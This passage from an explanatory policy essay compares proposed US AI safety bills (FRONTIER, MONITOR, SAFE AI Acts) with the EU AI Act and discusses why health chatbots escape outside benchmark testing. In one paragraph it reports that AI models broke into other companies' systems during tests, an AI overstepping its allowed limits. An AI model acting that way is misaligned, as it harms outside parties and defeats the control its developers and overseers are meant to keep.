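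The FRONTIER Act would make some of these voluntary practices legally required. Members of both parties introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, and it went to committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's two leading sponsors, very large developers of advanced AI would have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation to assess whether they were keeping the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. They would also have to report serious safety incidents. Breaking the rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an immediate risk of catastrophe.

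The bill would not prescribe one way of testing. Fathom, a group that supports it, approves of this because verifiers could improve their methods as the science develops, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. But if verifiers use different tests, their results may be no easier to compare than the companies' own. A verifier that depends on developers for business also has a reason to be lenient, although the risk of losing its licence would discourage this.

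In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue for the bill by citing incidents in which AI models broke into other companies' systems during tests. They write that the public learned of these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. As the head of Fathom, Freedman is a committed supporter of the bill, but this is still a strong argument for compulsory incident reporting. A benchmark cannot replace such reporting because it measures how a model handles prepared cases, and nobody had planned for these models to attack real companies.

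By early December, Congress had three competing proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
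| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Advanced models need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models have to meet government safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It is the only one with formal support from both parties, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, had not formally joined the revised version. None of the three was law, so none yet gave American companies a legal reason to care about an outside score.

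These bills also have little to do with everyday medical advice. The original FRONTIER Act is about catastrophic risks, and the bill text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) covers models that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A chatbot that tells a man with a head injury to wait could cause his death without causing the kind of catastrophe the Act addresses. A company could also build a specialist medical chatbot with computing far below the threshold.

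### What a health chatbot has to pass before release

The European Union has gone further than the United States. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies with the most powerful models must evaluate them for large-scale risks, but the Act does not set a minimum score on an outside medical benchmark.

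Neither US federal law nor EU law requires a general consumer chatbot to pass such a benchmark before people can ask it about their health. Stricter rules apply if the product counts as a medical device, which depends heavily on what the company intends it to do. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration may then have to review the product before it goes on sale. In the EU, software that helps diagnose or treat patients generally needs certification from an approved outside body, and the AI Act adds duties for AI in such devices.

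Despite OpenAI's disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment, people may use ChatGPT Health to decide whether an asthma attack needs an ambulance. A regulator can consider a company's advertising and other evidence of a product's purpose, not only its disclaimer, but a company that describes its chatbot as general information has a reasonable chance of staying outside the rules for medical devices.

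These rules give companies a reason to keep their claims vague. If a company advertised that its chatbot could diagnose pneumonia as well as a doctor, it would invite a regulator's attention and an outside test that might prove the claim wrong. A promise such as "support that people can trust" is much less likely to attract either.

Consumer protection law has a similar gap. US companies may not advertise deceptively and need evidence for factual claims, so an outside score could help a regulator challenge a claim that a chatbot is perfectly accurate or never hallucinates. The score would be of little use against a slogan that makes no measurable claim. Regulators could narrow the gap by requiring any company that promotes a chatbot for health questions to publish its results on an outside test of how the chatbot handles medical emergencies, whatever its advertising claims.
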